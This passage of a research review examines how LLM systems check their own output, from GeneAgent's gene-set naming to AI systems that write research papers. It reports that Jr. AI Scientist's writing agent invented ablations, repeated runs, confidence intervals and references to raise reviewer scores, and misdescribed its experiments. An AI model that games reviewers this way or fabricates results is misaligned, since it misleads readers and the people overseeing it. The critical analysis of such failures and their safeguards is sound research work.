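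2. Self-verification: the model turns the name into claims, such as that ERBB2, ERBB4, FGFR2, FGFR4, HRAS and KRAS are involved in RTK signalling. It looks up the genes in databases, compares the results with the claim, and labels the claim supported, partially supported or refuted.
3. Modification: the model keeps or changes the name, and revises the paragraphs if the name changes. It then verifies the paragraphs, claim by claim, and checks the name a second time.
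4. Summarization: the model uses the second set of verdicts to write the final name and explanation.

GeneAgent checks claims against 18 external databases, which it reaches through four interfaces. Only the evidence is external, since GPT-4 both writes the claims and interprets what the databases return.

| Interface | Databases | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| g:Profiler | Eight, including GO, KEGG and Reactome | The five most enriched terms for the whole list |
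| Enrichr | Four collections of pathways | The five top pathway names for the whole list |
| E-utils | Two, on genes and biomedical papers | Information about individual genes |
| AgentAPI | Four, on diseases, protein domains, protein interactions and protein complexes | Up to ten entries per query |

The total counts KEGG and Reactome twice, because both g:Profiler and Enrichr include them. GeneAgent mostly used the first two interfaces to check names and the last two to check statements about individual genes. In the tests, it made 19,273 database lookups for 15,848 claims, or about 1.2 per claim, so most verdicts probably relied on a single database.

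### Hiding the answers

Wang and colleagues tested GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets with known names: 1,000 from GO, 50 from NeST (a map of protein groups in cancer) and 56 from MSigDB (a collection of gene sets). They switched off, or "masked", g:Profiler for the GO sets because it could return the right name, and the test would then measure only whether GeneAgent can look up an answer. For the MSigDB sets, they masked the part of Enrichr that contains an MSigDB collection.

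The researchers compared GeneAgent with the same version of GPT-4, given the same first prompt but no verification. A program called MedCPT scored how close in meaning each proposed name was to the known one, with 1 as a perfect match.

| | GPT-4 alone | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, GO | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Average similarity, NeST | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| Average similarity, MSigDB | 0.722 | 0.736 |
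| Names scoring above 0.9, of 1,106 | 104 | 170 |
| Perfect matches, of 1,106 | 3 | 15 |

The overall gain was statistically significant, but the gain on the largest set was small. The rise in near-perfect names is more impressive. Scores on the GO sets also varied more, with the standard deviation rising from 0.157 to 0.174. This would fit a loop that improves some names a lot and makes others worse, though Wang and colleagues do not report separate repair and damage rates.

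Names with middling scores are often too broad. For a gene set called "regulation of cardiac muscle hypertrophy in response to stress", GeneAgent generated the name "regulation of cellular response to stress", which scored 0.695. GPT-4 on its own generated "calcium signaling pathway regulation", which scored 0.500. Among the GO names that scored between 0.7 and 0.9, about three-quarters were closer to a broader GO category than to the right one.

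The main comparison, with GPT-4 alone, is a kind of ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what that part contributes. Wang and colleagues ran a separate ablation of the verification strategy and report that its results support their design. The main comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the databases, because GeneAgent also calls the model many more times than the single prompt does.

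### Two tests with the answers in reach

In another test, GPT-4 listed several processes for each of the 56 MSigDB gene sets. Wang and colleagues counted a process as correct if it exactly matched a significant result from g:Profiler.

| Description of the genes in the prompt | Terms listed | Terms matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 348 | 195 (56.0%) |
| Summary based on GO | 410 | 282 (68.8%) |
| GeneAgent's verification report | 367 | 296 (80.7%) |

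They take the low share of unmatched terms as evidence that GeneAgent reduces hallucination. But g:Profiler supplied the right answers for this test, and GeneAgent could also use it to write its reports, since the masking removed it only for the GO sets. GPT-4 could therefore have copied some of the matching terms from the report. An unmatched term may also be true, because a true process with slightly different wording would not count as a match.

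The researchers also applied GeneAgent to seven gene sets they describe as novel, from mouse melanoma cells. Two experts, who did not know which system had written which text, preferred GeneAgent's output for six sets. They found neither output satisfactory for the seventh, where the name GeneAgent gave the set covered only 13 of its 49 genes.

The gene sets may have been new, but their reference names came from a KEGG enrichment analysis of the same genes. GeneAgent can query KEGG through two interfaces, and Wang and colleagues describe masking only for GO and MSigDB. GeneAgent's two exact matches, "Rap1 signaling pathway" and "Bacterial invasion of epithelial cells", are both KEGG categories, so it may have retrieved those names from KEGG.

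A category name can also be a poor description of what genes do in a particular experiment. The reference name for two of the melanoma sets was COVID-19. GeneAgent linked nearly all the genes in those sets to ribosomes, the structures that make proteins in every cell, and the experts preferred that answer to GPT-4's. The name COVID-19 would have been less useful to someone studying melanoma.

### True names rejected and false names accepted

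GeneAgent made 15,903 claims about the 1,106 gene sets. It could not check 0.4% of them because they contained no gene names. Of the rest, it labelled 84% supported, 1% partially supported and 8% refuted, and gave no clear verdict on 7%. At least one claim lacked support in 794 gene sets, and GeneAgent revised its output for 703 of those.

Some of these revisions made good answers worse. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe three failures in the *GeneAgent* preprint, with similarity scores in brackets.

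| Known name | GPT-4's first name | Result of the checks | Final name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative regulation of EGFR | EGFR Signaling Pathway Regulation (0.739) | Name refuted | Cell Proliferation and Adhesion Regulation (0.470) |
| Androgen response | Prostate Cancer Progression (0.615) | Name supported, then lost after checks on individual genes | Cytoplasmic Protein Interaction and Regulation (0.384) |
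| Response to pyrethroid | Catecholamine Biosynthesis (0.369) | Name supported | Catecholamine Biosynthesis (0.369) |

The first gene set contained EGFR, the gene for a growth-factor receptor, and EGF, the gene for a molecule that activates it. The top results from the databases included endometrial, prostate and breast cancer but no EGFR pathway, so GeneAgent rejected a name that was nearly right. Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to the limited scale of the databases. The cut-off at five results may also have contributed, because Reactome has an entry for EGFR signalling.

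In the second case, GeneAgent could not fully verify that KLK2 and KLK3 are well-known markers of prostate cancer. KLK3 is the gene for PSA, the protein measured in the standard blood test for the disease. The claim was common medical knowledge, but the lookup did not return it. GeneAgent then replaced a related, informative name with one vague enough to describe thousands of genes.

In the third error, by contrast, GeneAgent's check supported a wrong name from GPT-4. The set contained three genes, DDC, TH and SCN2B, and the correct answer involved pyrethroids, a class of insecticides. DDC and TH help make catecholamines, a group of chemical messengers that includes dopamine, so the databases returned evidence for GPT-4's name. GeneAgent noted in its verification report that SCN2B did not seem to be involved, but still labelled the claim supported. SCN2B was the best clue to the right answer,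 because it encodes part of a sodium channel and pyrethroids act on sodium channels.

Wang and colleagues attribute this error to a poorly matched database. In ordinary use, GeneAgent could also have consulted GO, which contains the right category. But masking GO makes the test more like research on an unknown process, for which no database has the answer.

### What the 92% figure measures

To check the verdicts, two annotators reviewed 132 claims from ten randomly chosen NeST gene sets and judged 122 of the verdicts (92%) correct. In its announcement, NIH (2025) described the annotators as "two human experts" and presented the figure as a sign of high performance in self-verification. According to the preprint's list of contributions, both annotators were among the paper's authors.

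Under their instructions, the annotators counted a verdict as correct if it fitted the evidence in GeneAgent's report, and did not have to check whether the claim was true. The rejection of the EGFR name would probably have passed this test, because the five results in the report did not mention EGFR signalling. The 92% therefore measures how often GPT-4's verdicts fit the evidence it retrieves, but a user also needs to know how often those verdicts are right.

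Suppose the retrieved evidence points to the right verdict for 90% of claims, and GPT-4 reads the evidence correctly 92% of the time, whether or not it is misleading. GPT-4 will then reach the right verdict on about 84% of claims (0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08), including the few where it misreads misleading evidence. The study doesn't measure how often the retrieved evidence points to the right verdict.

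The sample also had a higher share of claims that GeneAgent had refuted, 21% compared with 8% in the full set. The margin of error would run from about 87% to 96% if the 132 claims were independent, but it is probably wider because they came from only ten gene sets.

### What happens to new findings

A claim can fail a database check because it is false or because curators have not recorded it yet. The second explanation is much more likely for recent discoveries and little-studied genes. Ross, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2026) note in *SoftGene* that curated databases are often incomplete or biased towards well-studied genes.

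A hypothetical example shows how much the bias can matter. A model proposes 1,000 gene functions, of which 700 are true, and a checker rejects every function it can't find in a database. The databases contain none of the 300 false ones.

| Genes | True functions in the databases | True functions rejected | False functions rejected | Share of rejected functions that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
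| Well studied | 95% | 35 | 300 | 10% |
| Little studied | 30% | 490 | 300 | 62% |

A rejection is good evidence that a function is false if the gene is well studied, but most of the functions the checker rejects for little-studied genes are true, even though it follows the same rule. New suggestions would also be most useful for little-studied genes.

Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026), in *Affinage*, give an example of the delay. UniProt, a leading protein database, had no description of what the gene LENG8 does. All five papers on how it works appeared in 2025 and 2026, and they show that it helps keep faulty RNA from leaving the cell nucleus. A checker that consulted only UniProt would have found no evidence of this function. GeneAgent can also search for papers about individual genes, but it checks process names mainly with enrichment tools.

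Affinage avoids the delay by reading abstracts instead of databases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracts findings that rest on direct experiments, and Claude Opus 4.8 writes a description from those findings alone. Affinage produced descriptions for 2,807 human genes with an empty or very short function entry in UniProt. A model from another developer judged that the abstracts supported 97.95% of the claims it examined. This percentage measures faithfulness to the abstracts rather than factual accuracy.

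Affinage can also leave a gene without a description. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman tested this on 20 genes for which the literature they retrieved established no mechanism. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a description for 19 of them, and Opus 4.8 for only one. About a tenth of human protein-coding genes still have no usable description in the collection, mostly because nobody has established how they work.

None of GeneAgent's three labels fits a claim that the databases neither support nor contradict. In the EGFR example, GeneAgent's report said only that the data did not directly support the claim, and GeneAgent treated this as a refutation. A separate "not found" label would let it keep the name and warn the user that the evidence is missing. The label would not help with the pyrethroid error, where GeneAgent found evidence, but for too few of the genes.

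### Later systems

GeneAgent used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 trained on data up to September 2021. No test of the system with a 2026 model appears to have been published. Newer models may read evidence more carefully, but first drafts improved little in the years just after GPT-4. In *Gene-R1*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had four OpenAI models name 1,000 GO gene sets without a database check. On the average of three similarity measures, GPT-4 and o3-mini both scored 0.614, o1 0.626 and GPT-4o 0.629.

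In a talk about GeneAgent, Lu (2025), its senior author, listed its main limits: it handled only human and mouse genes, had difficulty with very large gene sets, and used no information about the experiment that had produced the gene list. *Knowledge-guided contextual gene set analysis with large language models* (Wang, Day and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's next system, cGSA, which addresses the last of these limits. cGSA first divides the genes into clusters and runs an enrichment analysis on each. GPT-4o then selects the results that fit the experiment, rather than proposing a name and checking it afterwards.

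On 102 gene sets from disease studies, experts judged 82.8% of cGSA's pathways to be functionally related to the published findings, and these covered 87.3% of the findings. cGSA returned about 15 pathways per set, compared with 107 from Enrichr alone. The comparison did not include GeneAgent, and only cGSA received information about the experiments. Starting with database results makes cGSA less likely to hallucinate a process, but also less likely to propose one that no database contains.

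Ross and colleagues tested GeneAgent on GO gene sets, where it scored 0.116 for word overlap with the correct name, below a plain prompt (0.133) and two other systems that use databases (0.144 and 0.146). SoftGene, their own system, scored 0.267. It had trained on 70% of the gene sets and could learn the wording of GO names, so its lead is weak evidence that its descriptions are more accurate. The result suggests that GeneAgent's small advantage over a plain prompt depends on the measure and the set-up.

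In *BIOGEN*, Hossain, Shoeibi and colleagues (2026) had a model explain groups of bacterial genes using papers and UniProt entries, then had three critics score each explanation. They report a hallucination rate of zero on five datasets. However, they counted an explanation as hallucinated only if it lacked a verifiable identifier for a paper or protein, so one that cited a real but irrelevant paper would not count.

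BIOGEN also gives each explanation a confidence label based on how its score ranks among the others. The top third always get "High confidence", even if all the explanations are poor.

### Critic prompts for relations in biomedical text

A critic prompt can avoid delays in database updates by checking a claim against its source text. Assi, Karabadji and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (September 2026). Relation extraction here means finding statements in abstracts that link genes, diseases or chemicals, such as that a mutation causes a disease.

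The model first lists the relations it finds. A second prompt then has it check whether the text explicitly supports each one, looking for negation, speculation and the wrong direction of effect. In one example, the model extracted "metformin treats patients" from a statement that the drug was not recommended for certain patients. During the check, it detected the negation and removed the relation.

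Assi and colleagues emphasise that there were fewer wrong relations and higher precision, the share of listed relations that are correct. The table also gives the number of correct relations, calculated from the published precision and the counts of wrong relations in 75 abstracts.

| Model | Wrong relations, before and after | Right relations, before and after | Precision, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
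| Llama 3.2, no worked example | 1,089 → 452 | 57 → 39 | 5.0% → 7.9% |
| Llama 3.2, one worked example | 395 → 234 | 59 → 52 | 13.0% → 18.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95 → 7 | 47 → 20 | 33.1% → 74.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 31 → 11 | 39 → 22 | 55.7% → 66.7% |

The critic gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet the highest precision in the study, but it discarded more than half of the correct relations along with nearly all the wrong ones. The abstracts contained about 635 relations, so the final list included only about 3% of them. Gemini 3 Pro's precision barely changed, rising from 38.3% to 39.9%, though it had found far more correct relations than any other model before the critic was applied.

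These figures need some caution because the paper gives 18.2% as Llama's precision after the critic in one place and before it in another. Some accurate relations were also marked wrong because their labels differed from the reference, so the task partly required the critic to predict which labels the dataset allowed.

A few wrongful rejections came from complicated grammar. The critic sometimes failed to connect a drug with its effect when a phrase such as "an inhibitor of Protein X" separated them. Others follow from the prompt, which tells the critic to label a relation speculative if the abstract says that two drugs may interact. The system then deletes the relation. This is reasonable if the extraction step has dropped the word "may", but researchers often report new findings in such cautious terms. Restoring the "may" would correct the overstatement and keep the finding.

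## Reflection rounds in AI systems that write whole research papers

The critic prompt for biomedical relations had the model compare each claim with an abstract that other people had written. A system that runs its own experiments has to compare its paper with its own code and results. Several such systems revise their drafts in rounds of feedback. A round can improve the paper's style, its reviewer score or the accuracy of its results, but improving one can make another worse. For example, adding a sentence about a successful control experiment makes a paper more convincing but less accurate if the system never ran the experiment.

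Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, describe one such system and the faults they found in its papers. Like a new student asked by a supervisor to improve on a published paper, Jr. AI Scientist receives the paper and its code and proposes a change to the method. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, then edits the code until the new version beats the old one. The system then runs ablations and writes an eight-page paper.

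The researchers started from three published papers on machine learning. Two were about recognising images that belong to none of a model's classes, and the third was about detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data. Miyai was the first author of both image papers, so the team knew that subject well when it checked the results.

### Four kinds of feedback

After writing a draft, the system goes through the following feedback three times.

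| Feedback on | Given by | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | The writing agent | Whether the text agrees with the results, the code and the citations, and whether each section has enough content |
| Form | The writing agent, with a program that finds typesetting errors | Style, layout and very short sections |
| Figures | A model that can read images | Whether each figure is informative and fits its caption and the text |
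| The whole paper | GPT-4o, acting as a conference reviewer | Weaknesses such as an unclear method or missing details |

Feedback on form can improve only the style. The consistency feedback has the best chance of making the paper more accurate, because the agent has summaries of the experiments and the code. GPT-4o receives only the paper, so it can point out that an experiment is missing but can't verify that a reported one took place.

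The prompt for the consistency feedback includes an instruction to report any mismatch between the paper and the results, but also a request for more compelling wording "Instead of flagging claims as overstated". A separate instruction file forbids a limitations section. The request and the ban could both make a paper more persuasive without making it more accurate. The finished papers exaggerated what their figures showed, although Miyai and colleagues did not test whether these instructions contributed.

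### Higher scores and less accurate papers

The main evaluation used DeepReviewer, a language model trained to imitate expert reviewers, which rates papers from 1 to 10.

| System | Papers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 3 | 2.75 |
| AI-Researcher | 7 | 3.25 |
| AI Scientist-v1 | 10 | 3.30 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 3.92 |
| Zochi | 2 | 4.50 |
| Jr. AI Scientist, all papers | 18 | 5.30 |
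| Jr. AI Scientist, selected papers | 3 | 5.75 |

Jr. AI Scientist had the highest ratings, but the table doesn't show how much the reflection rounds contributed, because some of the other systems started from a general idea or a code template rather than a finished paper with working code, and Miyai and colleagues did not rate their drafts before and after reflection.

For each of the three original papers, the system wrote six new ones. A researcher who knew the original well read all six, checked them against the results and code, and picked the best. For one of the image papers, the researcher chose a version that DeepReviewer had rated 6 over others rated 6.25 and 6.50. The higher-rated versions contained more invented numbers and claims.

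The team also submitted three papers from an earlier version of the system to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems act as authors and reviewers. The conference rejected all three, and eight of the nine reviews were "reject" or "borderline reject". The reviewers criticized small improvements, too few comparisons with other methods and a lack of repeated runs. These criticisms were fair, although one reviewer praised the strong baselines in a paper that another faulted for having few.

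### Experiments that never took place

During development, an AI reviewer sometimes commented that a paper lacked thorough ablation studies. The writing agent often invented some in the next revision, and the review score rose. The comment was reasonable, and a human researcher could have run the experiments. But at this stage the system could only edit the text, so inventing results was one way to satisfy the reviewer.

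To prevent fabrication, Miyai and colleagues told the agent not to invent data or results, and they gave it the real results in a clear format with a detailed description of each experiment. Providing this information was particularly important because the agent still tended to invent results when it knew too little about the real ones. Under the revision prompt, if a reviewer asks for an impossible experiment, the agent should first try to present the gap as a strength or a deliberate choice, and only then admit that the experiment is outside the scope of the study. This avoids fabrication but may hide a real weakness.

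Neither remedy was fully effective. The table gives examples from two of the three selected papers, which had been through all the reflection rounds.

| In the finished paper | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Averages over three runs, with significance tests and confidence intervals | The experiment ran only once |
| A test of a second scoring method | Nobody ran it |
| Performance fell from 93.0% to 92.1% when fixed settings replaced a changing training schedule | The experiment reversed the schedule instead |
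| 16 training images per class | There was one per class |
| "Multi-scale" analysis, a main part of the method and named in the title | The code contained it as an option, but the experiment did not use it |

The last example comes from the paper with the highest rating of the three, 6.25.

The invented confidence intervals would be hard to spot because they fit the rest of the paper. On one set of nature photographs, the results table shows an improvement of 2.9 percentage points, with an interval from 2.7 to 3.1. The other three intervals also contain the improvements in the table. The intervals would therefore pass a check for internal consistency, but comparing them with the experiment's files would show that there was only one run. Reviewers at Agents4Science had criticised the earlier paper on the same method for having no error bars. Miyai and colleagues do not report what led the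 agent to invent the intervals in the later paper, but including them would have answered that criticism.

Reflection also introduced errors in the references. While revising, the agent sometimes added wrong authors or papers that did not exist. Restricting the bibliography to records from Semantic Scholar, a search service for research papers, removed the invented references from the final papers. Some irrelevant references remained because the agent had only the abstracts of newly added papers.

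### Linking each number to its code

In the training-schedule example, the 92.1% figure evidently came from a real run, but the agent described the run incorrectly. A reader who could click on the number and see the code might notice the error. An earlier system, data-to-paper, provides such links. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to analyse a dataset and write up the results.

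The system works through up to 17 steps, including choosing a hypothesis, writing the analysis code and drafting each section. At each step, a program first checks the model's output for problems such as code errors, missing files or faulty references. At some steps, the model then acts as a reviewer in a second conversation. Finally, a person can add comments.

Suppose the analysis produces a regression coefficient of 0.69, and the paper reports that smoking doubles the odds of a disease. The links work as follows:

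1. The program attaches a label to every number in the results before the model sees them.
2. When the model uses a number, it must include the label.
3. If it calculates a new number, it must give the formula and an explanation. Here the formula is e^0.69, which is about 2.0.
4. The program rejects any number in the results section without a valid link.
5. In the finished paper, the reader can go from "2.0" to the formula, then to the table, the output file and the lines of code that produced it.

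If a value is missing, the model has to write "[unknown]", and the system then abandons the whole run. Rules like these should block invented confidence intervals in a results section, but they can't verify the text around a number, so the false description of the training schedule could still pass.

A correct link can also lead to faulty code. While trying to improve performance on unfamiliar images, Jr. AI Scientist often wrote code that adjusted each image's score using averages over the group it was loaded in. The standard test program loads familiar and unfamiliar images in separate groups, so the averages revealed information about the right answer. Performance appeared to rise, and every number would have had a genuine source. Miyai and colleagues write that experts would see the mistake immediately, but the agent did not know the conventions of the field.

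### Simple and complex goals

Ifargan and colleagues checked the analysis and text of the papers by hand. In some tests, the system chose its own research question. In others, it received the goal of a published study and tried to reproduce the findings.

| Task | Papers or runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question about a health survey or Twitter links between members of Congress | 10 | 2 had fundamental errors |
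| Reproduce a study of a policy change in newborn care | 10 | 2 misinterpreted a correct analysis |
| Reproduce a comparison of many models for placing breathing tubes in children | 10 | 9 had errors |
| Compare fewer of those models | 10 for each goal | 1 or 2 had errors |
| Compare many models, with human comments | 3 | None had errors |

The 10% to 20% error rate on simple tasks is a rough estimate, because two errors in ten papers are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 56%. For the narrower comparisons of models, the researchers stopped each run after the title and abstract, so those figures cover mistakes in the analysis but not in the rest of the text. Even so, the difference from nine failures in ten is too large to attribute to chance.

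The error rates also come from papers without the links, which the researchers added later, so the experiment doesn't show whether the links make a paper more accurate. The links mainly make it easier for a reader to check a paper, which can still misinterpret a result even if all its links are correct.

In the three runs with human comments, a person wrote two or three single sentences per run, usually while the system was writing code. All three runs succeeded, which would happen once in a thousand tries if each still had only a 10% chance of success. The comments almost certainly helped, though the true success rate with them could be as low as about 30%. People could comment only after the program and the model had approved a step, so any error they corrected had already passed both checks.

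Besides commenting, people removed irrelevant columns from the data and refined the descriptions and goals through trial runs. Less detailed descriptions could lead to more errors. Even in the runs without comments, a person approved each step. The system needed more rounds of correction to finish the analysis when goals were broader, so a user could watch the number of rounds as a warning sign without knowing the right answer.

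### Checks that a stage has to pass

*OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, August 2026) makes such checks a condition for moving on. It divides the work into choosing an idea, running experiments and writing the paper. When the model tries to finish either of the first two stages, a program inspects its submission and the record of what it has done. If a condition fails, the model receives the reason and has to keep working on that stage. A third set of checks compares the draft paper with the experiment record.

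| Condition | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one program ran successfully, and the system loaded the real dataset | The system analysed real data | The code may contain a mistake |
| Every reported number appears in a program's output | The number has a possible source | The text may attach it to the wrong quantity |
| The model gives the number of statistical tests it ran and corrects for them | The model has allowed for chance findings among the tests it counted | The tests may not suit the question |
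| The model states what the data cannot show | The field contains some text | The statement may be wrong or incomplete |

The third condition matters because a system that tries many analyses will eventually find an apparent effect by chance. If it runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

The team ran the system on 36 datasets, from seismograms to chest X-rays, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the main model. The checks rejected work 115 times, and only four runs passed both of the first two stages without a rejection. Sixty of the rejections were about which results the model presented as findings, and 49 were about fields it had left empty. Only one was for a number that did not appear in any output, so invented numbers were apparently rare, or at least rarely reached this check.

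A stage can also end without passing, because the number of steps is limited. This happened in one of the 36 experiment stages, and the system still wrote a complete paper.

The most common reason for rejection, with 51 cases, was leaving a statistically non-significant analysis among the findings. The model then had to move it to the run's record, which keeps it out of the paper. Across all the runs, 67 of 332 analyses ended up there. This stops the model from presenting a weak result as a discovery, but it can mislead readers by omission. The prompt applies the rule even to a failed test of the original hypothesis and adds that "the paper does not mention it". A paper could report seven successful analyses, all with correct numbers, without revealing that the main prediction had failed. The system must still count the omitted tests in its statistical correction, and it can make a negative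 result the main finding if nothing else holds up.

One of the seismology results shows that a correct number does not guarantee a correct conclusion. The system examined 750 recordings that a catalogue had labelled as noise. It wrote a detector for bursts that appeared on all three channels of a recording, and the detector flagged 163 of the recordings, or 21.7%. The checks could establish that this percentage came from code that had run on the data, but not what had caused the bursts. In the main text, Li and colleagues describe the percentage as the share of noise recordings with coherent bursts, but a figure caption presents it as the discovery that 21.7% of the noise labels "are real events". The share ranged from 0% to 65% across station networks, so a seismologist would want to examine the flagged recordings before accepting the caption's claim.

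Two language models gave the 36 papers average scores of 6.3 out of 10 overall and 7.7 for factual accuracy. To assess accuracy, they checked whether the headline numbers matched the system's own record of results. This measures faithfulness to the record, so a paper that faithfully reported a faulty analysis could score well. Li and colleagues also note that review scores are a poor measure of the value of the rule about number sources, because the rule does not directly change the text that the judges rate.

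OmniScientist has a simple safeguard for style edits. After the model polishes the prose, a program compares the new version with the old one and discards all the changes if any number, citation or claim differs. This could let a system improve its writing without changing the results.

Mathematics allows a much stronger check, because a program can test every step of a formal proof, whereas no program can settle in this way whether a burst on a seismogram was an earthquake. In November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in the proof language Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the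 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
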